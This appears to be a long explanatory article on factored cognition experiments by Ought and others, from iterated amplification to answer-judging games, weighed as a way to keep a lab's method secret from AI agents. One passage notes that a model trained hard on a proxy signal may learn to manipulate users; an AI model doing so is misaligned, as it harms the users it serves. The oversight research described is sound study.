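# How far research tasks can be split among workers who see only part: the evidence from factored cognition experiments

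## What it means to split a task among workers who see only part of it

Factored cognition means splitting a complex intellectual task into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker who sees only part of the task. The worker may be a person or a running copy of an AI model. The idea comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems, but it might also help a laboratory keep its methods secret when AI agents do its research. An agent that never learned a method cannot leak it, even if a competitor tricks the agent into talking or someone steals a log of its work. Can the laboratory split the research so that no agent learns the recipe, meaning the full set of choices that would let an outsider reproduce the result?

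Most of the evidence comes from people who had other aims. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, had volunteers and contractors solve problems that had been split into pieces. Builders of AI agent systems have since run related tests on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. This work provides evidence mainly on whether workers can do their pieces well without knowing the whole task, and much less on what they could have guessed about it.

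### Iterated amplification

The original motive was a problem in training AI. A model learns from a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing, and for many important tasks nobody can supply one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but no single person can judge a design for a city's transit system, and learning would be very slow if each design had to be tested for a decade. Developers who lack a signal tend to train on a substitute they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model trained hard enough on that substitute may learn to manipulate the users.

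Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed building the missing signal out of small pieces of work that people can supervise. In this scheme, iterated amplification, a person answers a question by putting a series of subquestions to several copies of a model and combining their replies. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, without the subquestions. Its replies are random at the start, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to answer those. With its help, the person can manage slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. In each round, the person working with the copies is a little more capable than the model alone, so the model always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, it ends up approximating what a vast team of copies of the person would have answered.

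According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still name the smaller parts of any piece of it, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. Defending a computer network, for example, breaks into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces is deciding whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

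Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where a given item lands after some number of steps. A question about 20 steps becomes two questions about 10 steps, the second starting where the first ended. The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that did the splitting, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples.

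The result is weak evidence about splitting, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place in these experiments and the researchers had picked problems with a known way of dividing them. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. The experiments also hid little from the model that answered the pieces. It could answer a 10-step question without knowing that the original question concerned 20 steps, but it saw the entire table, while the splitting algorithm saw only scattered entries. A secretive laboratory would want roughly the reverse, with a well-informed party splitting the task and poorly informed workers doing the pieces.

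Christiano and colleagues relied on argument for the claim that real tasks can be divided. They argued that the collaboration need not be efficient, since a team of ten copies that does ten per cent better than one copy already gives the model something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not suit parallel work, and they have no careers or office politics to interfere. Human organisations have all of these problems and still outperform individuals in many fields. The comparison with organisations is reasonable evidence that labour can be divided, but weak evidence that workers can succeed when they see only their own part, because people in an organisation usually know what the project is.

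### Ought's hypothesis

Ought set out to test the assumption on people. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described the aim as answering difficult questions with small pieces of thinking by "individual agents who don't know the big picture". The project's web page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to work out what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Unless you already know that area of physics, you will not learn enough in time. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, and each copy can hand tasks to 100 more. Each copy has 15 minutes to work, but its answer comes back immediately. Two rounds of delegation give you up to 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, though nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a process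 could and could not achieve.

The strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that any cognitive task can be split into self-contained pieces, and those pieces split again, until each takes a person about ten minutes. A cognitive task here is any task whose product is information or an answer to a question.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring each subtask to be self-contained, meaning that a worker can do it correctly without knowing anything about the larger task. In Ought's example, someone who has never seen a hard physics problem, and does not know that it involves physics, should still be able to solve a self-contained piece of it. Solving a given equation for one unknown would qualify. Ordinary teamwork rarely meets this standard. An engineer who designs the brakes for an electric car knows that they are for a car, and constantly uses that knowledge to guess a figure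 that the specification omits or to notice that a figure must be a misprint. Whoever writes instructions for a worker without that knowledge has to foresee and fill each such gap.

Ought expected particular trouble with problems that people solve only after a long period of learning. An exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook is one example. A reader who reaches it has worked through dozens of easier exercises and picked up concepts and hunches along the way. Workers with 15 minutes each don't have that background, so someone would have to write down, in usable form, what the reader would have absorbed. Much of research is similar. A researcher some months into a project knows which results to distrust and which ideas have already failed, and may never have written most of that down.

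*AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 summary of a course session on AI safety, lists Ought's simplifying conditions for the idea: the workers are well motivated, each is available for only a short time, and all have the same background knowledge. The summary also raises doubts about the hypothesis. Some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, but this is a weak objection because workers can take turns. A better objection is the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs playing over the internet. The amateurs lost even though strong players helped to coordinate them, which suggests that adding people does not always make up for what one expert has learned. However, the team members could all see the board, so the match is evidence about pooling weaker players, not about limiting what each of them sees.

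A laboratory with a secret method could rely on a much weaker claim than the strong hypothesis. Only its own kind of research needs to be splittable, the pieces can take hours or days if its agents can work that long, and one trusted party, human or machine, can see everything. However, the pieces must also reveal little about the method, which the hypothesis does not require.

### Context, labour and disclosure

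One way to judge a split is by how much context a worker needs to do a piece well. Context means everything the worker reads: the instruction, any background, earlier results, and notes from other workers. An experimenter can estimate how much is needed by withholding text and checking whether the work gets worse, but only if the workers really are separate. Up to the summer of 2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person broke a question down and then answered all the parts. That person remembered the original question at every step, however short the written instructions were. Ought therefore planned a trial with about five participants to find out how much harder the work becomes when workers are truly isolated.

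The later experiments, in which programmers took ten-minute turns on a problem and groups answered questions through trees of subquestions, did separate the workers. They also changed Ought's view of what to restrict. In its December update, Ought (2018) reported that limits of 90 seconds per piece made participants frantic and perhaps made the problems harder than necessary. It had come to prefer a bandwidth limit on how much text a worker may read or write, for example 400characters. This limits context directly, whereas a time limit does so only by making workers hurry.

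Splitting a task also adds work, because someone has to write the instructions, each worker has to read them, and someone has to combine the results. Ought reported that in its question-tree experiments, reading-comprehension questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, or 6 to 24 times as long. Iterated amplification can tolerate this much extra work because the model learns from the answers, so nobody ever runs the full tree of subquestions. But a laboratory that splits its research for secrecy has to do the extra work on every project. If it trained one model to produce the combined results directly, it would have built an agent that does the whole job, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the research.

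Disclosure, finally, is how much a worker can learn or infer about the recipe from its context. A short context can disclose more than a long one. Suppose a couple is secretly planning to move to Lisbon. They ask one friend, "Could you find out which schools in Lisbon take new pupils in January?" From that one line, the friend can infer the city, the month, and that the children are going too. They give another friend three pages of instructions for scanning old family photographs, covering resolution, file names and the order of the albums. The second friend learns nothing about the move. Both errands are self-contained, because neither friend needs to know about the move to do them. So a worker may be able to do a piece without knowing the larger task and still be able to work out what that task is. Labour also varies separately from disclosure. The three pages may have taken the couple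 an evening to write, while the line about schools took a few seconds.

How much a worker infers depends on what it already knows. A friend who has heard the couple complain about their jobs would infer more from the question about schools than a stranger would. An AI agent that has read most of a field's published literature is more like the friend. Measuring what such an agent can infer is a separate problem from measuring how well it does its piece.

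Ought studied context and labour, and it did so for the sake of supervising AI. It wanted to use machine learning to support careful reasoning, and for that it needed records of people thinking in explicit steps, each with a known and limited input, which a model could then learn to imitate. Short, isolated pieces have the advantage that no reasoning builds up unseen in one worker's head. In a tutorial chapter with the same title as the project page, Ought's *Factored Cognition* later tied the approach to systems in which people supervise each step of the reasoning and not just the final result. (The chapter also uses the word "recipe" for a program that breaks a task down, which has nothing to do with a secret method.)

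Secrecy is not one of these aims, which affects how the experiments should be read. If a worker keeps misunderstanding a subtask, the person who wrote the instruction can add a sentence about what the answer is for. For Ought this is a simple fix, because the sentence fits easily within 400 characters and may save an hour of confusion. But in a laboratory trying to keep its method secret, the same sentence could reveal more than the rest of the instruction.

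## Programming in ten-minute turns, 2017–2018

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris read Christiano's writing on amplification and proposed trying the idea as a game. A team works on a hard programming problem, but no member may spend more than ten minutes on it. The organiser emails the problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email to send to the second player. The second player does the same for the third, and new players keep joining until somebody has the answer.

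Shlegeris illustrated the game with a puzzle about cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. Shlegeris did not know how to solve the puzzle and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident of solving it alone in five hours.

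Shlegeris suggested that players keep track of the work with a running list of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who saw three possible approaches could add a task for investigating each, and a fourth for reading the three summaries and pursuing the most promising approach, instead of trying one. Other players might spend their turns condensing earlier notes.

Shlegeris wanted to know how much this would slow work down, and how the slowdown would depend on turn length. Ten-second turns seemed impossible and two-week turns much easier. Some programming, such as building an app's interface, might take less than twice as long, because the steps come in an obvious order. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools seemed likely to fail however many copies of Shlegeris took turns at it.

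### Ought's version

Ought took up the game the following year. Ben Goldhaber, who built the software, ran it from September to November 2018 with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that members solve by writing programs. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are six ways for 5, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but far too many to list for 100, so a player needs a method of counting and then working code. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

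The first player received the problem, a shared Google document for notes, and a code editor in the browser. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the document and the code, and so on until someone computed the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically. Players could otherwise organise the work as they liked, because Ought wanted to see what strategies they would come up with. In its other experiments that autumn, people had to work through trees of subquestions.

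Just understanding such a problem can easily take ten minutes, so most players could contribute only by doing a small piece that an earlier player had prepared.

### Four problems solved out of 40

In its December 2018 update, Ought counted 98 users, who had made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours. An attempt must mean one player's turn, since 281 ten-minute turns come to about 47 hours. A later count gave 103 volunteers and about 48 hours. In both counts, the players had solved four problems.

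The relay took 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes on the four problems it solved. The estimated times for one person working alone were 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes. In total, the relay took 240 minutes, about 1.7 times the 141 minutes estimated for one person.

This comparison understates the relay's slowdown because it leaves out every chain that failed. The solved problems account for only four of the 47 hours. Dividing all 47 hours by the four answers gives nearly 12 hours per answer, about 20 times the solo estimates. That figure overstates the slowdown, since a person working alone would also have failed on some problems, and some unfinished chains had made real progress. The true slowdown is probably between these figures, but there is too little data to say where.

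Many chains were also short. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. Judging by the times, two of the four successes were in this group. The other 13 problems in it provide little evidence about the relay because hardly anyone worked on them. Players solved only two of the 25 problems that had five or more turns.

The solved problems were probably the easier ones. The table shows how many Project Euler members have solved each of 12 problems from the relay.

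| Problem | Result in the relay | Members who have solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting Summations | Solved | 35,249 |
| Reversible Numbers | Solved | 20,139 |
| Palindromic Sums | Solved | 16,758 |
| Prize Strings | Solved | 8,829 |
| Problem 500!!! | Unsolved | 5,209 |
| Step Numbers | Unsolved | 4,501 |
| Sum of a Square and a Cube | Unsolved | 4,084 |
| Prime Triplets | Unsolved | 3,518 |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | Unsolved | 2,352 |
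| Prime Triples and Geometric Sequences | Unsolved | 2,181 |
| Maximum Length of an Antichain | Unsolved | 1,067 |
| Empty Chairs | Unsolved | 1,059 |

Each of the four problems solved in the experiment has more solvers on Project Euler than any of the unsolved ones. These counts are a rough measure of difficulty, partly because older problems have had longer to collect solvers. They may also include people who used AI. According to Project Euler's *Upcoming Changes (Ratings, Ranks, and Moderators)* (2026), cheating and generative AI had made the site's data on its fastest solvers unreliable. But age does not explain the whole pattern, since Project Euler published Step Numbers and Prize Strings three months apart in 2008, and Prize Strings has almost twice as many solvers. Programmers working alone for a limited time would probably have solved the same four problems first, so this pattern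 is not evidence that splitting the work caused the failures.

### A one-line bug and ten pages of notes

The players' work within the chains is more informative than the success rate. In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours of turns on Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656. The problem asks how many step numbers below 10^40 contain all ten digits.

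No computer could check every number in that range, but a short program can count the ones that qualify without listing them. Stephan Brumme's solution in *Problem 178* builds the numbers one digit at a time. At each point the program needs only to know which digits have appeared so far, what the current digit is, and how many digits remain. These have at most 409,600 combinations, and the program finishes in less than a hundredth of a second.

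The relay players' code also used a bitmask, a row of yes-or-no entries, to record which digits a number contained. One line wrongly marked the number's first digit as absent. If that digit never appeared again, the program would leave the number out of the count. The players had otherwise made substantial progress, but the bug was still there when the last of them finished. By then there was too much code for a newcomer to search in ten minutes.

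A small test would probably have exposed the bug. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, because each digit has to appear exactly once and the number cannot start with zero. A program with this bug would find none. However, a player has to understand the puzzle to think of the test, and has to understand the code to find the faulty line. One participant later said that some work in the relay was hard to hand over separately for the same reason, because finding a bug often requires knowing both the problem and the program.

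Long notes caused trouble too. The same participant sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the entire turn, leaving no time even to restate the problem for the next player. On Prime Triples and Geometric Sequences, the document became so messy that players used some of their turns to tidy it and work out what to do next.

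If a player spends *r* minutes of a ten-minute turn reading, only 10 − *r* minutes are left for new work, so the job takes 10/(10 − *r*) times as long as it would without the reading. Four minutes of reading makes it take about 1.7 times as long, which happens to match the four solved problems. Nine minutes makes it take ten times as long, and at ten minutes no new work gets done, however many players join. In a two-hour turn, four minutes of reading adds less than 4 per cent to the total time. But bigger tasks also tend to produce longer notes, so longer turns would not remove the problem entirely.

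### What helped

Players added labels in square brackets to the notes and struck through old text so that later players could see what to read and what to skip. Ought reported that spending part of a turn preparing for the next person, for instance by restating the problem more simply, also seemed to help. Other useful habits were writing tests for parts of the solution and keeping a task list that separated good next steps from tasks that were still too vague.

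The participant who had struggled with the ten-page notes made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. One puzzle about prime numbers needed code that could quickly check whether a number is prime. A player could write this in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle, because one sentence describes what the code must do and the player can test it on known primes. After watching the games, Goldhaber similarly concluded that people dividing up a problem should decide early what each piece should return to the person who asked for it.

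Several other chains show players building on inherited work. Players solved Prize Strings in only three turns. Seven people worked on Empty Chairs and steadily improved a solution that relied heavily on mathematics, but they did not finish it. After 13 attempts on A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by only a hundred-millionth. Project Euler accepts only exact answers, so the last two count as failures, as do problems on which players made almost no progress.

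### Why the failures are hard to interpret

Ought drew no firm conclusion from the relay about whether people can solve hard problems in pieces. Players varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved these problems even working alone with unlimited time. Ought also found that people needed several attempts to learn to make the next player's job easier rather than get as far as possible themselves. Players took fewer than three turns each on average, and a smaller group did much of the work, so many of the others probably left before they had learned this. The players were also mostly strangers, so they could not be confident that the code they inherited was correct.

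Goldhaber later judged the experiment not very informative about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software might each explain the poor results. Ought could have separated these causes from the effect of splitting the work by randomly assigning programmers of similar skill to work alone or in a relay on the same problems, and counting the time spent on failures in both groups. Nobody ran that comparison, and the solo times are only estimates.

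The individual failures are better evidence than the overall score, because they show what information a handoff left out or made hard to find. But there are only a handful, and the organisers chose them as instructive examples. Ought began running relays with fixed teams to address some of the difficulties, but then decided not to continue the project. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that from March 2019 its experiments with people split up the work of evaluating answers instead of the original tasks.

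### The relay limited time, not access

The relay's results on context also call for caution because players were not isolated from the larger task. Each could read the original problem, all the earlier notes and the code, and the software had a chat where players could discuss strategy. The ten-minute limit only restricted how much of this material a player could take in. When a player got nowhere, the cause might have been missing context or too much text to read in the time.

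Shlegeris's email version came closer to limiting access, because each player decided what the next one would receive. After running the experiment, Goldhaber wanted a similar feature that would let players hide details so the next person saw only what mattered and could find their place in a long document. Similar software could help a laboratory keep a method secret if a trusted party chose what to hide.

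Ought's arrangement would be a poor model for such a laboratory. Any player in a long chain could have copied the whole document in seconds, including the failed approaches, and an AI agent can read ten pages much faster than a person can. The primality test is a more promising example, because a player could have written it from a one-line request. In the relay, though, the player who wrote it could still scroll up and see what it was for.

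## Answering questions through trees of small subquestions, 2018–2019

Players in the relay could divide the work however they liked, and everyone could see everything. Ought's other experiments in the autumn of 2018 restricted both. They used Mosaic, a web app that Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber had built for Ought earlier that year. In Mosaic, every piece of work is a question. A worker who needs help has to ask a smaller question, and whoever answers it does not see what the answer is for.

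### How Mosaic splits a question

Each question has its own page, called a workspace, which shows the question, any notes, and earlier subquestions with their answers. A worker who opens it can answer the question, add notes or ask another subquestion. Each new subquestion gets its own workspace, where a different worker answers it or asks further subquestions. Answers go back to the workspace where the subquestion was asked, until the original question has an answer. The questions form a tree with the original one at the top.

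Long documents do not fit into a question, so workers refer to them with pointers, which are links to a piece of text. A worker can also pass on a pointer without opening it. In Ought's *Patchwork*, a companion program built on the same idea, a worker can ask who wrote a certain book and then use the unopened answer to ask where that author was born, without ever learning the author's name. A laboratory could use the same method to let an agent pass along material it cannot read.

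Most of the Mosaic experiments used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. An invented question in the same style shows the process. A passage of 700 words describes a girl's year in her aunt's house, and the question is how the girl's attitude to her aunt changes. The options are from fear to pity, from distrust to respect, from admiration to resentment, and from indifference to affection. Reading the passage at 250 words a minute takes nearly three minutes, so a worker with 90 seconds cannot finish it. The first worker instead writes three subquestions, using pointers for the parts in square brackets:

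1. How does the girl feel about her aunt in [the first paragraph]?
2. How does the girl feel about her aunt in [the last paragraph]?
3. Which of [the four options] best fits a change from [answer 1] to [answer 2]?

A second worker reads the first paragraph, in which the aunt counts the spoons after every meal and the girl keeps her hands in plain view, and replies that the girl is wary. A third worker reads the last paragraph, in which the girl watches her aunt talk a debt collector out of the house, and replies that the girl is impressed. A fourth worker, who has seen none of the passage, can compare "wary, then impressed" with the answer options and choose "distrust to respect".

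The fourth worker's piece is self-contained, but the second worker's is less so than it looks. If the second worker had replied that the girl is afraid, which the paragraph also allows, the fourth might have chosen "fear to pity". Someone who knew the options would have looked for evidence that distinguishes fear from distrust. The first worker could have included the options in the subquestion, but this would have made it longer and revealed the exam question. Nobody in this tree reads the middle of the passage, and checking it would take more subquestions.

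Ought had planned for a human manager to decide which workspace each participant would see next, but the job turned out to be harder than expected, so the programmer Zak Miller automated it. His scheduler kept two people from working on the same page at once, spread the work evenly over the original questions, and made sure that subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

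Workers can also be isolated from earlier work in the same workspace. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* favoured a design in which workers lose their train of thought whenever they ask a subquestion, and keep only what they wrote in the notes. Even combining the replies then involves a handoff, because whoever combines them has to rely on the notes to know why an earlier worker chose those subquestions.

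### Seven sessions in late 2018

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI) and similar organisations. Together, the participants spent about 50 hours, including time discussing strategy. All but one session used SAT reading questions. Every session except the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

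The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought blamed on the one-hour sessions. A split question took at least one to two hours, or 6 to 24 times as long as one person needs. Ought did not specify whether this was elapsed time or total labour. If it was elapsed time, the total labour was probably somewhat higher. In the second session, the group worked on five questions. If about seven people divided their time evenly among them, each question had about 1.4 people working on it, and the labour was roughly 8 to 34 times what one person needs. Both ranges are minimums, because most questions were still unsolved when the hour ended.

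A short question can take an hour of labour to answer. If each worker asks three subquestions and the splitting stops after three levels, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, these take an hour, not counting the time needed to combine the replies. A fourth level adds 81 workspaces and about two more hours.

Workers on different branches may also do the same work twice. If two people each need to know what the girl thinks about the spoons, both have to read the paragraph, since neither knows about the other. Vaniver (2019), a contributor to an online forum for AI safety research, raised this as a general objection to trees. Someone designing a car considers each part separately, but then changes it after learning what the other parts require. Workers on separate branches cannot easily make such changes because they cannot talk to each other.

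The participants also needed shared habits. For example, each workspace had a time budget, and a worker could pass part of it on with a subquestion. It was unclear whether workers who could not make good use of their remaining time should use it anyway or return it. Ought collected proposed rules for such cases, but participants did not yet follow them consistently. Ought concluded that a mostly fixed team with time to develop expertise would do better than a changing group.

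Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The groups had not yet answered the SAT questions reliably. Ought was confident that these participants could learn to, given more practice and more time per question, but thought it had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, later said the early experiments were meant to improve the setup, not to gather data about the main question. The participants knew the theory behind the experiments, so they may have written better subquestions than newcomers would have.

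SAT questions are a fairly easy test of how much context workers need, because one short passage contains everything required for the answer. Somebody can always point to the relevant paragraph, which is impossible with the unwritten knowledge that researchers rely on.

### Time limits, bandwidth limits and oracles

These frantic 90-second turns led Ought to prefer a bandwidth limit, such as 400 characters into a workspace and 400 out. Four hundred characters is about 70 words, whereas someone reading 250 words a minute can read about 375 words in 90 seconds. The bandwidth limit therefore gives workers much less context but more time to think about it. The difference is larger for AI agents. They can read a long document in seconds, so a 90-second limit would barely restrict what they see, while a 400-character limit would restrict them as much as it restricts a person. However, only the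 last of the seven sessions dropped the time limit, so Ought based its preference on participants' experience rather than a measured comparison.

To reduce the labour, Ought also added oracles, who were participants with full background information and unlimited budgets. If a subquestion could clearly be split, Ought would learn little from watching people split it, so an oracle answered it directly. The other participants could then concentrate on the branches where success was in doubt. In the example about the aunt, an oracle might describe the girl's feelings in the last paragraph and leave the ambiguous spoons to the isolated workers.

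The disadvantage is that a successful tree with oracles does not prove that isolated workers could have completed it alone. That conclusion requires the organisers to be right about which branches are easy. An oracle may also make up for a badly written question without anyone noticing. If a subquestion asks only "Is she angry?", an isolated worker has to guess whether "she" is the girl or the aunt, but an oracle who has read the passage can often tell.

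A laboratory with a secret method could instead use oracles as trusted agents for the branches that reveal the most about the method, even if isolated workers could do those branches well. This would save less labour, because the most revealing branches may not be the largest.

### A computation that splits completely

At about the same time, Ought fully succeeded in splitting a very different kind of task. Derek Elkins, a research engineer who joined in November 2018, wrote Affable, a successor to Patchwork. Like Patchwork, Affable stores what people do in each workspace. When an identical workspace comes up, Affable repeats the stored action, on the assumption that a person would make the same choice.

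Elkins tried this on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x is a function that returns whatever it receives, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first. Despite its simplicity, the language can express any computation that a computer can perform. Elkins asked what two expressions evaluate to:

- (λx.x)(λy.y) gives λy.y, because the first function returns its input.
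- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) gives λw.w, because the function returns the first of its two inputs.

The subquestions followed a standard procedure called the CEK machine, which keeps track of the current expression, the values of the variables, and what to do with the result. An introduction by the computer scientist Matt Might explains that an expression in the language it evaluates is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another. The procedure has a fixed next step for each kind. For example, it looks up the value of a variable, and it works out a function and its input before applying the function.

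Ought reported that these two examples were enough to automate the evaluation of every other expression in the language. Affable could handle exponentiation and programs that never finish. Elkins read the stored actions as program code and confirmed that they were correct.

Pointers help explain why two examples cover so many cases. A worker can decide what to do with a function applied to an input by knowing only that the expression has this form. The function may be one symbol long or a thousand, and its contents can stay behind a closed pointer. Large expressions therefore repeatedly produce the same small workspaces.

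The result shows that workers with very little context can together carry out any fully specified computation. But nobody has fully specified how to answer an SAT question. The first worker has to decide whether comparing the opening and closing paragraphs is a sensible approach, and that depends on a passage the worker has not read. In research, too, running a settled procedure should be much easier to split up than choosing which procedure to try.

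The wording of some questions suggests how to split them. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions such as where the river that begins at Shannon Pot ends. The first step is to name the river, and the second is to find its mouth, which someone can do without having heard of Shannon Pot. The system searched Google for answers to the subquestions and got about 30 per cent of the original questions right.

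In a second project, GPT-2 learned to split numerical estimates into steps. The number of cells in a tiny frog, for instance, is the volume of the frog divided by the volume of one cell. The model's steps matched people's 15 per cent of the time. GPT-2 was a weak model, so its results are poor evidence about how well such questions can be split.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers, which it called factored generation, to asking them to evaluate answers, which it called factored evaluation. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question of what the nouns were.

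The size of the trees was one reason for the change. Ought had considered keeping them small by using experts as oracles for most branches and letting an adversary choose which of the others to expand. The adversary would win by finding a place where splitting failed. But an experiment with experts and an adversary was already close to one about judging answers. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, and Ought saw little point in building an answer from small pieces if an expert or a trained model could produce it directly and someone could check it.

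The other reason was that a judge's choice between two answers provides useful feedback for training a model. A model can learn by imitating a person's answer, but if it cannot imitate that answer exactly, it also needs feedback on which of its own attempts is better.

A typical question in the new experiments was what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts could quote the review, and the rules prevented them from faking a quotation or lying about its position in the text.

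Each of the judge's questions started a new round of the same game. The experts gave competing replies, and a different judge, who could also ask up to six questions, decided which to accept. A branch ended when a judge could choose without asking anything.

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method in a June 2019 talk, using a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice mixed with wood pulp. The judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert says it had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have succeeded if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who has never heard of the project.

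The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other, and learns that the team on the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. This seems to favour the project, so the next question is how strong the argument is. A few steps further down, a judge must decide whether the team doubted that the material would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes one in which the team builds a small boat but doubts that an aircraft carrier is possible. A judge who knows nothing about the project can see that only the second quotation answers the question.

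This final choice needs very little context. The judges higher up had more to work out, since one of them had to realise that what is true of a small boat might not be true of an aircraft carrier. Any adult has the general knowledge to do that. In a specialised field, the equivalent step might require knowing that a certain result often fails to hold at larger scale, and a judge who didn't know this might not think to ask.

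Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains that the judge was limited to a little text to imitate situations where experts know far more than the person relying on them, such as a patient deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Ought planned to widen the gap gradually, from experts who had read an article to experts who had read a book, could search the internet, or had years of training. But genuine quotations finally settled each disagreement in the experiments, and a patient's decision has no single text to quote from. In a laboratory, experiment logs that agents can quote but not alter could be a partial equivalent.

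Unlike the 2018 sessions, these experiments let the experts read the whole text and gave only the judges a narrow view. For a secretive laboratory, they provide some evidence about whether agents that know little can check research done by agents that know everything, but much less about whether the poorly informed agents could do the research themselves.

### Unfinished trees and missing strategies

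The trees remained too large. Each judge could ask only six questions, but each question could lead to six more, so two levels could hold 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. Ought described an extreme case that also had 42 subquestions, although they probably didn't form two full levels. Twenty-two people had worked on 195 assignments in this tree over more than two months, and the original question still had no answer. That is between four and five assignments per subquestion, which is unsurprising if each subquestion needs a reply from both experts and at least one turn by a judge. It is also only about three assignments a day, so for much of the two months, probably no one was working on the tree.

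Unfinished trees cannot show whether a strategy leads to the right answer. Ought therefore introduced a version of the game in which the experts agreed to dispute only one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. On a path five levels deep, the judges would have five subquestions to settle, compared with as many as 9,330 in a full tree. As with oracles, this reduction depends on well-informed people choosing where poorly informed people should look.

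Ordinary mistakes were another problem, because a judge who misreads one sentence can give the win to the dishonest expert. Suppose a correct result depends on ten judgements, and each judge is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten are right only 60 per cent of the time. Ought began looking into giving the same piece to several people and taking a vote. With three judges for each piece, the chance of ten correct majorities rises to 93 per cent, at three times the labour. But a vote only helps when the judges make different mistakes. If all three lack the same context, they are likely to make the same wrong choice.

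Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge by themselves once people had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Some useful tactics did emerge, but many depended on the details of the game or on the texts being music reviews, and Ought wanted methods that would work on other subjects. It concluded that inventing such methods takes a few people fully focused on the problem, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

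Participants and staff proposed several ways to have the experts do more of the work. In one, the judge always began by asking how to compare the two answers, then followed that procedure. Another had the experts estimate how likely each answer was to be better and identify the parts most likely to mislead. A third had them divide their answers into separate claims and give evidence for each. Ought considered none of these sufficient.

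By its 2019 report, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest answer, even when the question was about a music review. The experiments had not shown that reliable judging was impossible either, because the rules had changed so often and so few trees had been finished. Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies and to test them first on single-layer trees. One of the remaining proposals was for the experts to write out a complete argument in advance, so that judges could check it piece by piece. Ought's next study tested arguments of this kind.

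## Judging an argument one step at a time, 2020

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues, which reports the best-measured of Ought's experiments on people. Judges in the earlier experiments could read only 650 characters and had to think of useful questions as they went along. In the new study, an expert wrote a complete argument in advance, and each judge assessed one step without seeing the rest. The trees therefore had a fixed size, and Ought could count how often isolated judges reached the right answer.

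### Claim trees

Each argument was about a film review from the website of the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the review and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or at least 90 per cent confident that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree, made up of subclaims supporting the root claim and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert who had read the review added rebuttal quotes to undermine each step.

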